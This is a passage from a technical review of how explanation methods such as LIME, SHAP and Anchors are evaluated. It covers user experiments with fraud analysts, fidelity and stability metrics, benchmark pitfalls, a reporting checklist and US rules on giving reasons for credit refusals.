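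Students' ratings of an explanation poorly predicted how much it helped them. They rated the composite highly, but it made almost no difference on the income data. In the counterfactual test on reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −3 and +5 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. Studies that measure only opinion or use therefore warrant caution. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP increased their trust in a prediction. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations, but nobody tested whether the nurses interpreted them correctly.

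#### What prediction tests miss

Scores also depend on which questions the test includes. One review in the experiment called a film "bittersweet", and Anchors gave that single word as the reason for the positive prediction. The edited version replaced the word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and didn't help predict the new output.

The same problem arises with the bank's form. Suppose people see an explanation of the signed form with "no" on both pages. Unweighted LIME misleads them if they are asked what happens when one answer changes. Shapley values mislead them if they are asked what happens when both change, because the values count both "no" answers in favour of passing, yet the form still passes with two "yes" answers. The anchor for this form covers neither question. A test designer could therefore make either LIME or Shapley values look better by choosing the questions,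 even unintentionally.

Predicting a classifier's outputs is also different from making good decisions with it. A loan officer who can predict every output may still not know which are mistakes. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who use a classifier's advice mainly need to know when not to rely on it, which tests of whether they can predict its outputs don't measure. It cites a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that such tests were of limited use for predicting success in real tasks.

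### Decisions in fraud review

Two experiments measured real decisions by the same three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed online purchases that a random forest had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. Both compared LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) found that the analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the classifier's score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

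Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work, compared with half in the original experiment. Analysts could also pass a case to a senior colleague. The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, which gives more weight to expensive purchases and to missed fraud. Two control groups of transactions came with fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Each condition had 500 transactions.

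| Information shown | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per decision | Analysts "sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 | 12% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 | 24% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 | 33% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 | 36% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 | Similar to score alone |
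| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 | Similar to score alone |

The explanations were not significantly better than the score alone, and they slowed the analysts down. The times include ten minutes for each case passed to a colleague. Real explanations did no better than fake ones. The analysts noticed the fake explanations and said they felt less confident using them, but this didn't change their results.

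LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest loss of revenue. The differences could be due to chance, but they show how much the choice of measure matters. Approving every transaction would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, but would have let through all the fraud.

Fake explanations are a useful control in other tasks too. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. Highlighting words with LIME improved their decisions, but so did highlighting words at random. Without the random highlights, the improvement would have been attributed to LIME's explanations, even though it doesn't require a correct explanation.

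### Automatic scores and analysts' judgements

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether automatic scores predict how people respond to explanations. It compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they replace hidden values. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Each participant saw some cases without an explanation. For the other cases, the display always showed the classifier's score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short reasons in words.

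The table compares two automatic scores, variants of deletion and insertion, with the participants' responses. The last three columns are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means an improvement over no explanation. For clarity, it means participants found the version clearer than the average explanation.

| Replacement for hidden values | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
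|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Average value | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Any value in a range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Values from one past case (marginal) | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Each value from a separate past case | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Values that fit the known ones (conditional) | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
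| A changed case with a target output | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Past cases with chosen outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Participants found the version with the best deletion score most confusing. The version with the best insertion score, which also had the most concentrated attributions, was the next most confusing. Across individual cases, no automatic score was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and more concentrated explanations were associated with lower confidence. This is direct evidence against treating a short list of features as a sign of comprehensibility, at least when every explanation shows only the top four.

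No version significantly affected accuracy, but several raised confidence. The conditional version's odds ratio of 1.58 means that if 30% of decisions were made with strong confidence without an explanation, about 40% would be with that version. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

Rising confidence without rising accuracy is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that people followed bad advice more often. In the 2022 fraud experiment, the analysts also became more confident, but they passed about as many cases to colleagues as before. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), lists of important features made people more confident, but they agreed with the system less, so confidence can evidently rise for reasons other than trust in the classifier.

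### Why results don't carry over

Participants' expertise varies widely across these experiments. Hase and Bansal chose students with some training because the explanations involve probabilities, so the results may overstate how well loan applicants would understand such explanations. For four of the five datasets in the 2026 audit, only 10–13% of participants said they knew the subject. Experts may understand an explanation more easily but learn less from it. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that their classifier relied on the same signals as the analysts, in which case explanations would give the analysts little new information.

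Comprehensibility also depends on the task. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 percentage points but, if anything, made forward predictions slightly worse. Clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* preferred SHAP for a quick overview, but in uncertain cases they wanted explanations of what would change the result. These are preferences, but they suggest a single comprehensibility score for SHAP would be misleading even within one hospital.

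The effect of the display is hard to separate from the effect of the method. The 2022 fraud experiment showed six features in red and green, while the 2026 audit showed four with reasons in words. Cutting the list to four features discards more of an explanation that spreads its attributions over 20 features than of one that concentrates them on three. Using the same display for every method makes the comparison fair, but the result still applies only to that display. The fraud analysts suggested using explanations to rearrange the screen so that they would not have to search the whole transaction, but neither experiment tested this.

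Experiments with experts also take a lot of time, and the effects may be too small to detect. The 2022 experiment required 3,500 professional reviews for its seven conditions. With 500 decisions per condition, an experiment can reliably detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to about 87%, but detecting a rise to 83% takes about 2,600 decisions per condition, even if every decision is independent. A bank would welcome three extra percentage points, so a non-significant result doesn't show that explanations are useless. With the version that had the best accuracy result in the 2026 audit, someone who is normally right 80% of the time could be right anywhere from 77% to 87% of the time.

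### Automatic scores for screening

User experiments take so much time that researchers need some way to decide which explanations to test, and automatic scores can help. For example, if analysts have only a minute per case, researchers can rule out a display of 54 attributions without an experiment. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also consider the scores useful for debugging. For these uses, a score only has to catch obvious failures, not measure understanding. But a concentration score isn't reliable enough to do this alone, because a damaged explanation can score better than the intact one.

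A score can guide the choice between two reasonable explanations only if it predicts which one will help people more, including for people and data not used to develop the score. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* comes close to this for decision trees. It first measured how well people understood different trees for identifying suspected cancer, then trained a model to predict comprehension from a tree's characteristics. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, the approach improved both people's understanding and their classifications.

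*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) simulated the user to compare three attribution methods, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, for fraud review. When the simulation used the explanations without the transaction data, LIME did worst, possibly because it kept listing the same features. The analysts in the 2021 experiment liked LIME least, probably for the same reason. The simulation therefore matched their preferences, but the 2022 experiment found no significant difference between the three methods in the analysts' decisions.

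The 2026 audit tested whether scores predict clarity and confidence, but not whether they predict accuracy, which barely differed between the eight versions. Researchers can't validate a score meant to predict better decisions until they find a task in which some explanations measurably improve decisions and others don't.

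## Benchmarks that score methods on several properties

Two methods often explain the same prediction differently, and a practitioner has to decide which explanation to use. Several benchmarks score many methods on fidelity, stability and other properties to inform this choice. Their rankings depend heavily on the metrics and settings, and some of the metrics fail simple tests.

### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

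Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into conflicting explanations. They described four kinds of conflict:

- The explanations have different top features (21 people).
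- The top features come in a different order (18).
- A feature counts towards the prediction in one explanation and against it in the other (19).
- Two features of special interest, such as salary and credit score, swap places (16).

All but one of the 25 said that the sizes of attributions from different methods are not comparable. The bank's forms support this view, since EXPLAIN, LIME and SHAP gave different numbers there although none was wrong.

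Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six metrics of agreement. Suppose SHAP and LIME explain a rejected loan application as follows, where negative numbers count against repayment:

| | Debts | Income | Job | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.20 | −0.12 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| LIME | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.02 |

The first four metrics use only the top features, here the top three by size. The last two use any set of features the user selects, here all four.

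| Metric | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that are in both lists | 100% |
| Rank agreement | Share that are in both lists at the same rank | 33% |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same sign | 67% |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and the same sign | 33% |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders | 0.80 |
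| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 83% |

Feature agreement falls from 100% to 50% when the top two features are compared instead of the top three. The most serious conflict for the applicant is probably the job, which helps according to SHAP and hurts according to LIME, but the rank correlation of 0.80 does not reveal this.

Krishna and colleagues applied their metrics to six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation in that experiment was below 0.5.

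In a separate online survey, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. The journal version, Krishna (2024), states more mildly that practitioners often use ad hoc rules and may be relying on misleading explanations. The survey is small and doesn't show how often the wrong choice led to a bad decision.

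In one interviewee's example, two methods disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against refusing a loan. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction if told that the bankruptcy counted towards refusal, but not if told the opposite. But choosing the explanation that seems more sensible would be a mistake if the classifier really did treat bankruptcy as a good sign.

Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for investigating such conflicts:

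1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare how they hide features and what replacement values they use.
3. Estimate each method's sampling error by running it with many more samples.
4. Treat the conflict as a real disagreement only if these checks don't explain it.

EXPLAIN and unweighted LIME give different numbers for the bank's signed form with matching answers because LIME always replaces a hidden answer with its opposite. The procedure identifies this reason at its second step, but the bank still has to decide which number to show the customer.

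### Nine methods scored on ten properties

Software toolkits make it easy to compute scores. Quantus (Hedström et al., 2023) includes several dozen metrics. OpenXAI, whose artificial data came up earlier, also ranks methods on public leaderboards. Users of both toolkits must still decide which metrics matter and how to combine them.

Canha's Lisbon thesis, *Building a Benchmark Framework for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (2022), attempted a broader comparison. It merged 60 evaluation properties from the literature into ten and scored nine methods on them. The methods explained three classifiers that predicted heart disease from 11 features, trained on 527 patients and tested on 175. The table shows some of the results for four of the methods, with ranges across the three classifiers.

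| | LIME | Shapley values by sampling | KernelSHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs (lower is better) | 0.08–0.12 | 0.23–0.28 | 0.05–0.06 | 0–0.01 |
| Fidelity | 83–90% | No score | No score | 100% |
| Change in explanation when the class changes (higher is better) | 0.32–0.41 | 0.21–0.27 | 0.21–0.23 | 0.34–0.62 |
| User can set the length | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Canha concluded that CIU (Contextual Importance and Utility) covered the ten properties best. CIU measures how much the output can change when one feature's value varies, and where the current output falls in that range. Kary Främling, who supervised the thesis, developed CIU. Canha discloses this, but it is a reason to look closely at the scoring.

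Canha gave a fidelity score of 100% to every method that uses no surrogate and does not assume linearity, reasoning that surrogates lower fidelity. Canha did not measure this score. Even a program that assigned random attributions would get 100%, because a method can describe the classifier badly without using a surrogate.

In another test, the explanations had to recover the weights of a linear regression, and only CIU returned the same importance for every patient. Even exact Shapley values can't pass this test, because they depend on each patient's feature values as well as on the weights.

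Shapley sampling scored lowest of the four methods on stability and KernelSHAP scored second highest, yet both estimate Shapley values. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the two programs' sampling procedures and settings. Canha ran one program with its default settings and reduced the number of samples in the other to save time.

Canha didn't combine the ten properties into a total, and any total would depend on how they were weighted. Suppose one method scores 0.9 for fidelity and 0.6 for stability, and another scores 0.7 and 0.9. The second has the higher average (0.80 to 0.75) if both properties count equally, but the first does (0.80 to 0.77) if fidelity counts double. Canha's advice to check fidelity and stability first, and consider presentation only for the methods that pass, avoids part of this problem.

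### Settings that matter more than the method

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) studied which components of image explanation methods affected their scores, whereas researchers usually compare complete methods. Pihlgren and Främling freely combined ways of dividing the image into regions, choosing which regions to hide, and calculating attributions. They tested the resulting versions, over 300 in total, on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks.

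They used the attribution formulas of CIU, EXPLAIN, LIME, SHAP and RISE, and adapted EXPLAIN's formula to copies with several hidden regions. To score an explanation, they removed pixels twice, first from least to most important and then from most to least important, and averaged the probability of the predicted class each time. The score is the first average minus the second. The table gives scores in percentage points and omits CIU because they used it only with copies that hid one region or all but one.

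| Altered copies per image | EXPLAIN | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, regions hidden at random | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400, regions hidden at random | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000, regions hidden at random | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| 400, starting with very few or nearly all regions hidden | 9.0 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 |

With thousands of random copies, the four formulas scored within two points of each other, while going from 50 copies to thousands raised LIME's score by 19 points. Dividing the image into regions that follow its colours scored 2.2 to 2.9 points higher than using a plain grid. Smoothing the attributions across the borders of the grid's regions raised the grid's score by 1.4 to 1.9 points, about as much as the largest difference between the four formulas on that grid.

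The formula sometimes matters, though. With 50 random copies, EXPLAIN and RISE scored more than twice as high as LIME and SHAP, probably because LIME and SHAP had to fit about 50 numbers (one for each of up to 49 regions, plus a constant) to only 50 outputs. EXPLAIN and RISE take averages, which are less sensitive to noise.

These results also rely on a single replacement for removed pixels, the image's average colour. Pihlgren and Främling used the difference between the two removal orders because earlier work had found it more reliable than either order alone. But Picard and colleagues later found that rankings by a similar combined score still changed depending on the replacement.

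In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tried to hold such settings constant. They compared 13 methods on 17 metrics, using four models that read a document's text, layout and image together. Gradient methods score every pixel and each of the numbers that represent a word, while perturbation methods usually score larger units, so perturbation explanations look simpler. Saifullah and colleagues therefore summed all attributions over whole words and image patches before scoring them.

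They also tested replacement values before using them, to find ones that didn't create off-distribution inputs. They replaced between 10% and 80% of each document's parts at random and measured how much the models' performance fell. A small fall can mean that the inputs stayed on-distribution, but it can also mean that the replacement left some of the information in place.

Few methods did well on all criteria. Occlusion, which hides one part of the input at a time, did best overall. Many fidelity metrics also hide parts of the input and record the change in output, so Occlusion may have benefited from resembling the test, much as RISE did on the deletion test with black pixels.

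### Rebuilding a classifier from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer used the rebuilt predictor described earlier, which adds up one curve per feature, as a test that doesn't hide anything. Their full comparison covered 13 real datasets, eight for predicting classes and five for predicting numbers. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset: random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. They repeated everything on 20 random splits of the data.

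SHAP attributions can be used in the curves directly. LIME gives slopes, so Selbæk and Hammer multiplied each slope by the feature's distance from its average. The other two methods, partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE), already produce curves. ALE adds up the changes in output over many short intervals of the feature, so it creates fewer impossible combinations of values than PDP.

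The table shows R² against the model's own outputs. In the second column, the values within each curve are randomly shuffled. In the third, the curves are unshuffled, but the program may stretch or shrink each one to fit the model better.

| Method | Intact | Shuffled | Intact and refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
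| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average, so the test is sensitive to what the explanations contain. SHAP reproduced the models best and LIME worst, while the difference between ALE and PDP was small enough to be due to chance.

#### LIME's attributions are too small

Refitting lifts LIME from 0.540 to 0.762. LIME's software uses a form of regression that shrinks the coefficients towards zero, so its curves can have roughly the right shape but be too flat. If curves that would otherwise reproduce a model perfectly are shrunk to a fraction c of their correct size, then

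R² = 1 − (1 − c)²

Curves at half their correct size would score 0.75, and refitting would raise the score to 1. This shrinking may matter little to a user who reads only the order of LIME's reasons, provided it affects all features alike, but it could badly mislead someone who reads "job: 0.05" as five percentage points. A benchmark that reports only the first or only the last column of the table would misrepresent LIME to one of these users.

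#### SHAP's lead depends on related features

SHAP outperformed PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets, and by 0.096 on average across all 13. PDP outperformed SHAP on all five artificial designs with independent features, but only by 0.005. Selbæk and Hammer's proof about PDP predicts this result.

Related features can make PDP less accurate. Suppose a form has three boxes and passes only if all three are ticked, and every customer ticks either all of them or none, with equal probability. If PDP sets one box to "ticked" and leaves the others as they are in the data, half of the forms pass. If it sets the box to "not ticked", none do. Each box's curve therefore goes from 1/4 below its average to 1/4 above it. Adding these three deviations to the average output of 1/2 gives 1.25 for a form that passes and −0.25 for one that fails, so R² is only 0.75.

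SHAP gives each box a value of +1/6 on a ticked form and −1/6 on an empty one, which reproduces both outputs exactly. PDP's curves are all too large by the same factor, so multiplying each by 2/3 would raise PDP's R² to 1 as well.

This suggests a practical check, which Selbæk and Hammer also tested. If refitting PDP's curves improves the match on new data, the features are probably related. When the artificial features were independent, refitting gave almost no gain for three of the four kinds of model and a small loss for random forests. When the features had a correlation of 0.30, R² rose by 1–2%, and at 0.85 it rose by 4–59%, depending on the model. A bank could run this check on its own classifier without modeling how its applicants' features are related. The check can reveal a relationship, but the gain varies too much between models to measure its strength.

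#### How much the explanations add

Selbæk and Hammer also built curves without any explanation method. They sorted instances into groups by one feature, averaged the model's outputs in each group, and refitted the resulting curves. These scored 0.781, compared with 0.805 for PDP, 0.806 for ALE and 0.823 for SHAP. They conclude that the explanations contribute something beyond this averaging. The differences were statistically significant for SHAP and PDP, but the evidence was weak for ALE (p = 0.08).

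They say that this control scores lower than every explanation method, but they left LIME out of that comparison. LIME's refitted score of 0.762 is below the control's 0.781, so simple averages of the model's outputs reproduced the whole model better than LIME did. The test combines hundreds of local explanations into one global summary, which LIME was not designed for, so LIME may still be useful for a single applicant.

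On the classification datasets, Selbæk and Hammer also measured how well the rebuilt predictors ranked the true outcomes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The original models scored 0.917 on average, the predictor from SHAP 0.895 and the one from LIME 0.845. A linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.883, higher than the predictors from ALE and LIME. Selbæk and Hammer therefore recommend the test for checking how much of a model an explanation conveys, but advise against using it to choose an explanation to serve as a predictor.

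#### Limits and a reversed sign

Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their test doesn't measure comprehensibility, so an explanation could spread its information over 40 features and still score well. The test also can't score how well a method shows the way features combine, and they didn't check how the results depend on the number of groups used to build the curves.

Selbæk and Hammer left out two datasets that matter for interpreting the results. One was a well-known set of German credit records, in which most columns have only two values after encoding. A curve for such a column has just two points, so the test can hardly distinguish the methods. A bank whose data has mostly yes-or-no features would have the same difficulty. On the other dataset, PDP failed so badly for one model that the result dominated the averages. Selbæk and Hammer admit that removing this dataset also removed the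 clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

When LIME explains a numeric output, its standard program stores the coefficients in two places, and the more obvious one has all the signs reversed. Reading the coefficients from there turns every reason for a prediction into a reason against it, so LIME scores worse than no explanation. Selbæk and Hammer noticed the problem during development and now run an automatic test in which LIME explains a function that rises with one feature and must return a positive coefficient. Without such a test, researchers could publish the error as a property of LIME.

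The way the predictor is built can also keep the score from measuring anything about the explanation. This happens if the predictor estimates a new applicant's output by adding up the SHAP values of each similar past applicant and averaging the totals. Each applicant's SHAP values always add up to that applicant's output minus the average output, so invented attributions with the same totals would give the same prediction.

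### Testing the metrics on damaged explanations

In their damage test of six metrics, Selbæk and Hammer added increasing amounts of noise to the curves or shuffled their values, and recorded how often each metric rated the intact version as better. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A noise level of 1 means the noise is as large as the curve's own variation.

| Metric | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled | Average |
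|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Rebuilding the classifier | 93% | 96% | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 89% | 96% | 35% | 74% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 36% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity | 34% | 33% | 34% | 28% | 32% |

Selbæk and Hammer's own metric did no better than faithfulness correlation. They point out that they damaged the same curves that their metric uses, which may have helped it.

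The shuffled explanation got the better infidelity score about two times in three. Shuffling keeps the same attributions but assigns them to the wrong feature values, and Selbæk and Hammer think infidelity mostly tests the sizes of attributions. Part of the reason may be that they perturbed the features with small random changes, in which case infidelity compares each attribution with the output's rate of change.

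If a model's output equals one feature, whose average is 0, then an instance's SHAP value is the feature's value x, while the rate of change is always 1. For small changes with variance σ², the instance's infidelity is σ²(x − 1)². Shuffling attributions among instances leaves the set of attributions unchanged, so the average infidelity also stays the same. The metric therefore can't detect the damage in this example, though it might have done better with a perturbation that replaced whole features.

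Complexity and sparseness metrics give better scores to concentrated attributions, and noise tends to make one feature's attribution very large by chance, which improves both scores. Neither metric is meant to measure fidelity, and a short explanation can be valuable. The result is mainly a reason to avoid benchmarks that add such scores to a total, because the total can rise when the explanation gets worse.

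The high scores also need caution, because the 98% success rate applies only to the kinds of damage tested. Noise and shuffling both make an explanation jagged, which is probably why max-sensitivity did so well, although it only compares explanations with each other. Flattening all of an explanation's curves would damage it but improve its max-sensitivity score. Doubling every attribution would not change its faithfulness correlation. A fuller test would include other kinds of damage.

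### Whether the metrics agree

According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found in 2020 that several popular fidelity metrics correlated only weakly with one another, and that the method ranked first by one metric was often ranked last by another. Some metrics also depended strongly on settings that their inventors had not documented. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) extended this comparison of metrics to classifiers for tabular data.

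Later results are more mixed. Selbæk and Hammer used six metrics to rank SHAP, LIME, PDP and ALE on each model. The ranking from their own metric had an average correlation of 0.45 with the one from faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with the one from infidelity. Its correlations with the rankings from max-sensitivity, complexity and sparseness were close to zero. This would be expected if the first three metrics measure fidelity and the other three measure something else, but the rankings often differ even among the first three.

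Saifullah and colleagues found moderate to strong agreement among several fidelity metrics and among several complexity metrics. They judged two metrics unreliable: Monotonicity, which checks whether features with larger attributions affect the output more, and a version of infidelity that replaces features with a noisy baseline. Infidelity did poorly in two studies with different data and perturbations, so using it as a benchmark's only fidelity metric is risky.

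Agreement between metrics doesn't prove that they are right. Complexity and sparseness behaved almost identically in the damage test, and both scored the damaged explanations as better. Fidelity metrics that replace features in the same way can also share an error. Checking metrics against explanations of known quality is therefore more informative than checking them against each other.

### One name for several properties

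Comparing results across papers is harder because researchers use the same word for different properties. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define consistency as the chance that two instances with the same explanation also get the same prediction:

consistency(x) = P( f(x′) = f(x) | x′ has the same explanation as x )

This is at least the fifth meaning of the word in the literature on explanations. The last column of the table shows whether a useless program that gives the same explanation for every applicant and classifier would pass.

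| Source | Meaning of "consistency" | Would the useless program pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Rules from different training sessions classify cases alike | Yes |
| Lundberg and Lee | A feature's number doesn't fall if the feature contributes more | Yes |
| The 2018 list | Explanations are similar across classifiers that predict alike | Yes |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | Repeated runs on the same instance give the same explanation | Yes |
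| Dasgupta and colleagues | Instances with the same explanation get the same prediction | No |

The useless program would score 5/8 on the bank's forms by the last definition. A quarter of the forms pass, so two forms chosen at random get the same result with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 5/8. A bank would learn very little from the phrase "high consistency" in a product description that didn't define it.

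An estimate of a property can be misleading even when the property is clearly defined. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its values add up to the output minus a constant, so two instances with identical values must have the same output. But when the researchers estimated consistency from data, SHAP scored 0.03 or less on all six datasets, because exact SHAP values almost never repeat and the estimate counts an explanation that occurs only once as a failure.

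Rounding the values to one decimal place raised the score to 0.95 on census data and 0.93 on bank marketing data, but left it at 0 on a chess dataset. Rounding creates repeats, but it can also merge explanations that belong to different predictions. The scores after rounding therefore apply to a coarser explanation than the one SHAP produced.

Which method was most consistent also depended on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two groups with different shares of high earners and kept the classifier the same. Anchors was the most consistent method in one group, and SHAP, after rounding, was the most consistent in the other. A ranking from one bank's customers might therefore not hold for another's, even if both banks used the same classifier.

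"Sufficiency" is just as ambiguous. Dasgupta and colleagues use it for the chance that inputs meeting an explanation's conditions get the same prediction, which for Anchors is the average precision. Higher is better for this measure, but lower is better for the measure of the same name from research on text. Canha treats fidelity and faithfulness as two properties, while most other authors use them as synonyms.

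Two surveys try to organize this vocabulary. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* rewrites metrics from many papers in one notation and groups them by what they calculate. It found that different papers call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues did similar work for their seven properties. Readers can use the surveys to translate terms between papers, but the two surveys list different numbers of properties, and neither list matches the one from 2018.

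*What Makes a Good Explanation?* also treats properties as a link between a method and its use. A loan applicant who plans to change something needs a short list in which every item would affect the decision. A scientist looking for unknown protein interactions may prefer a long list with some false leads, because missing a real interaction is worse than checking a false one. A benchmark could serve both by reporting false and missing features separately, but a single fidelity score combines them in a fixed proportion.

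### A reporting checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Researchers would use it to state the choices that determine what their numbers mean, not to rank methods.

| What to report | Problem this would expose |
|---|---|
| 1. The model and the output explained | One study uses probabilities, another log-odds |
| 2. The features, their grouping and any changes for display | Image regions of different sizes |
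| 3. The baseline | Comparison with zero or with the average applicant |
| 4. How the method hides features | Marginal or conditional SHAP |
| 5. The sampling strategy or exact algorithm | KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP under the name "SHAP" |
| 6. Which mathematical guarantees hold | Attributions that don't add up to the output |
| 7. Number of samples, seeds and uncertainty | Defaults that favour one program |
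| 8. The result of a randomisation check | Attributions that hardly depend on the model |
| 9. One fidelity or stability metric of each kind | Claims based only on plausible examples |
| 10. Known weaknesses in this setting | Related features such as income and debt ratio |

For the eighth item, researchers randomise the model's weights, or retrain it on shuffled labels, and check whether the attributions change, because attributions that stay the same can't reflect what the model learned.

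The checklist would have made several of the comparisons above easier to interpret. Items 5 and 7 would have shown readers of Canha's stability table that the two Shapley programs used different sampling. Items 3 and 4 would explain many of the conflicts that the data scientists described to Krishna and colleagues. Sarpong and Commey also show that all ten items fit in about ten lines, using an invented example of a credit-risk model explained with TreeSHAP. The example includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

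Researchers who followed the checklist could still pick whichever fidelity metric favours their method. They also wouldn't have to report software versions or run a test with a known answer. LIME explanations with reversed signs would pass a randomisation check and a stability metric, although they would probably score badly on faithfulness correlation.

The credit-risk example reports an infidelity of 0.012, measured with small random changes to the features. That number means little alone, and Selbæk and Hammer's test suggests that a shuffled explanation might score just as well. Also reporting the score of a deliberately damaged explanation would take little extra work and would show whether the metric distinguishes the two explanations.

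## Reasons for refusing credit

A lender in the United States that refuses someone credit must give the principal reasons. When a machine-learning model made the decision, the lender needs a method for extracting those reasons from the model. SHAP and LIME may produce different lists of reasons, and the applicant receives only one list, so the lender has to choose between methods.

### The legal duty in 2026

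The duty dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. Shanklin and colleagues describe what the official interpretation of the regulation asks of lenders:

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
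- The lender may choose its own method of selecting reasons.

The interpretation gives two example methods. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those at or slightly above the pass mark. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) adds that the regulation discourages notices with more than four reasons.

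In 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said that the duty to give reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew this guidance in 2025, along with other guidance. In April 2026 a final rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its effects, whatever the lender intended. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the rule left the duty to give reasons in place.

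The 2022 guidance included a reminder to lenders to validate any method that approximates a model, but Blattner and colleagues note that it did not specify how. Lenders therefore lost no prescribed test when the guidance was withdrawn.

### Tests of commercial tools

Blattner and colleagues ran such tests on tools of the kind lenders can buy. Their study, a joint project of the research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford University, first appeared in 2022. It covers products from seven technology companies, five of which supplied reasons for refusals, and open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. The researchers judged the tools on three properties:

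- **Fidelity:** the ability to reliably identify features that are relevant to a model's prediction.
- **Consistency:** how far different tools name the same features for one model, or one tool names the same features for different models.
- **Usability:** whether the information helps people act as the regulation intends. For a refused applicant, they took this to mean a feasible path to approval within a year.

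Under the 2018 definition, only the comparison between models counts as consistency. The comparison between tools measures agreement.

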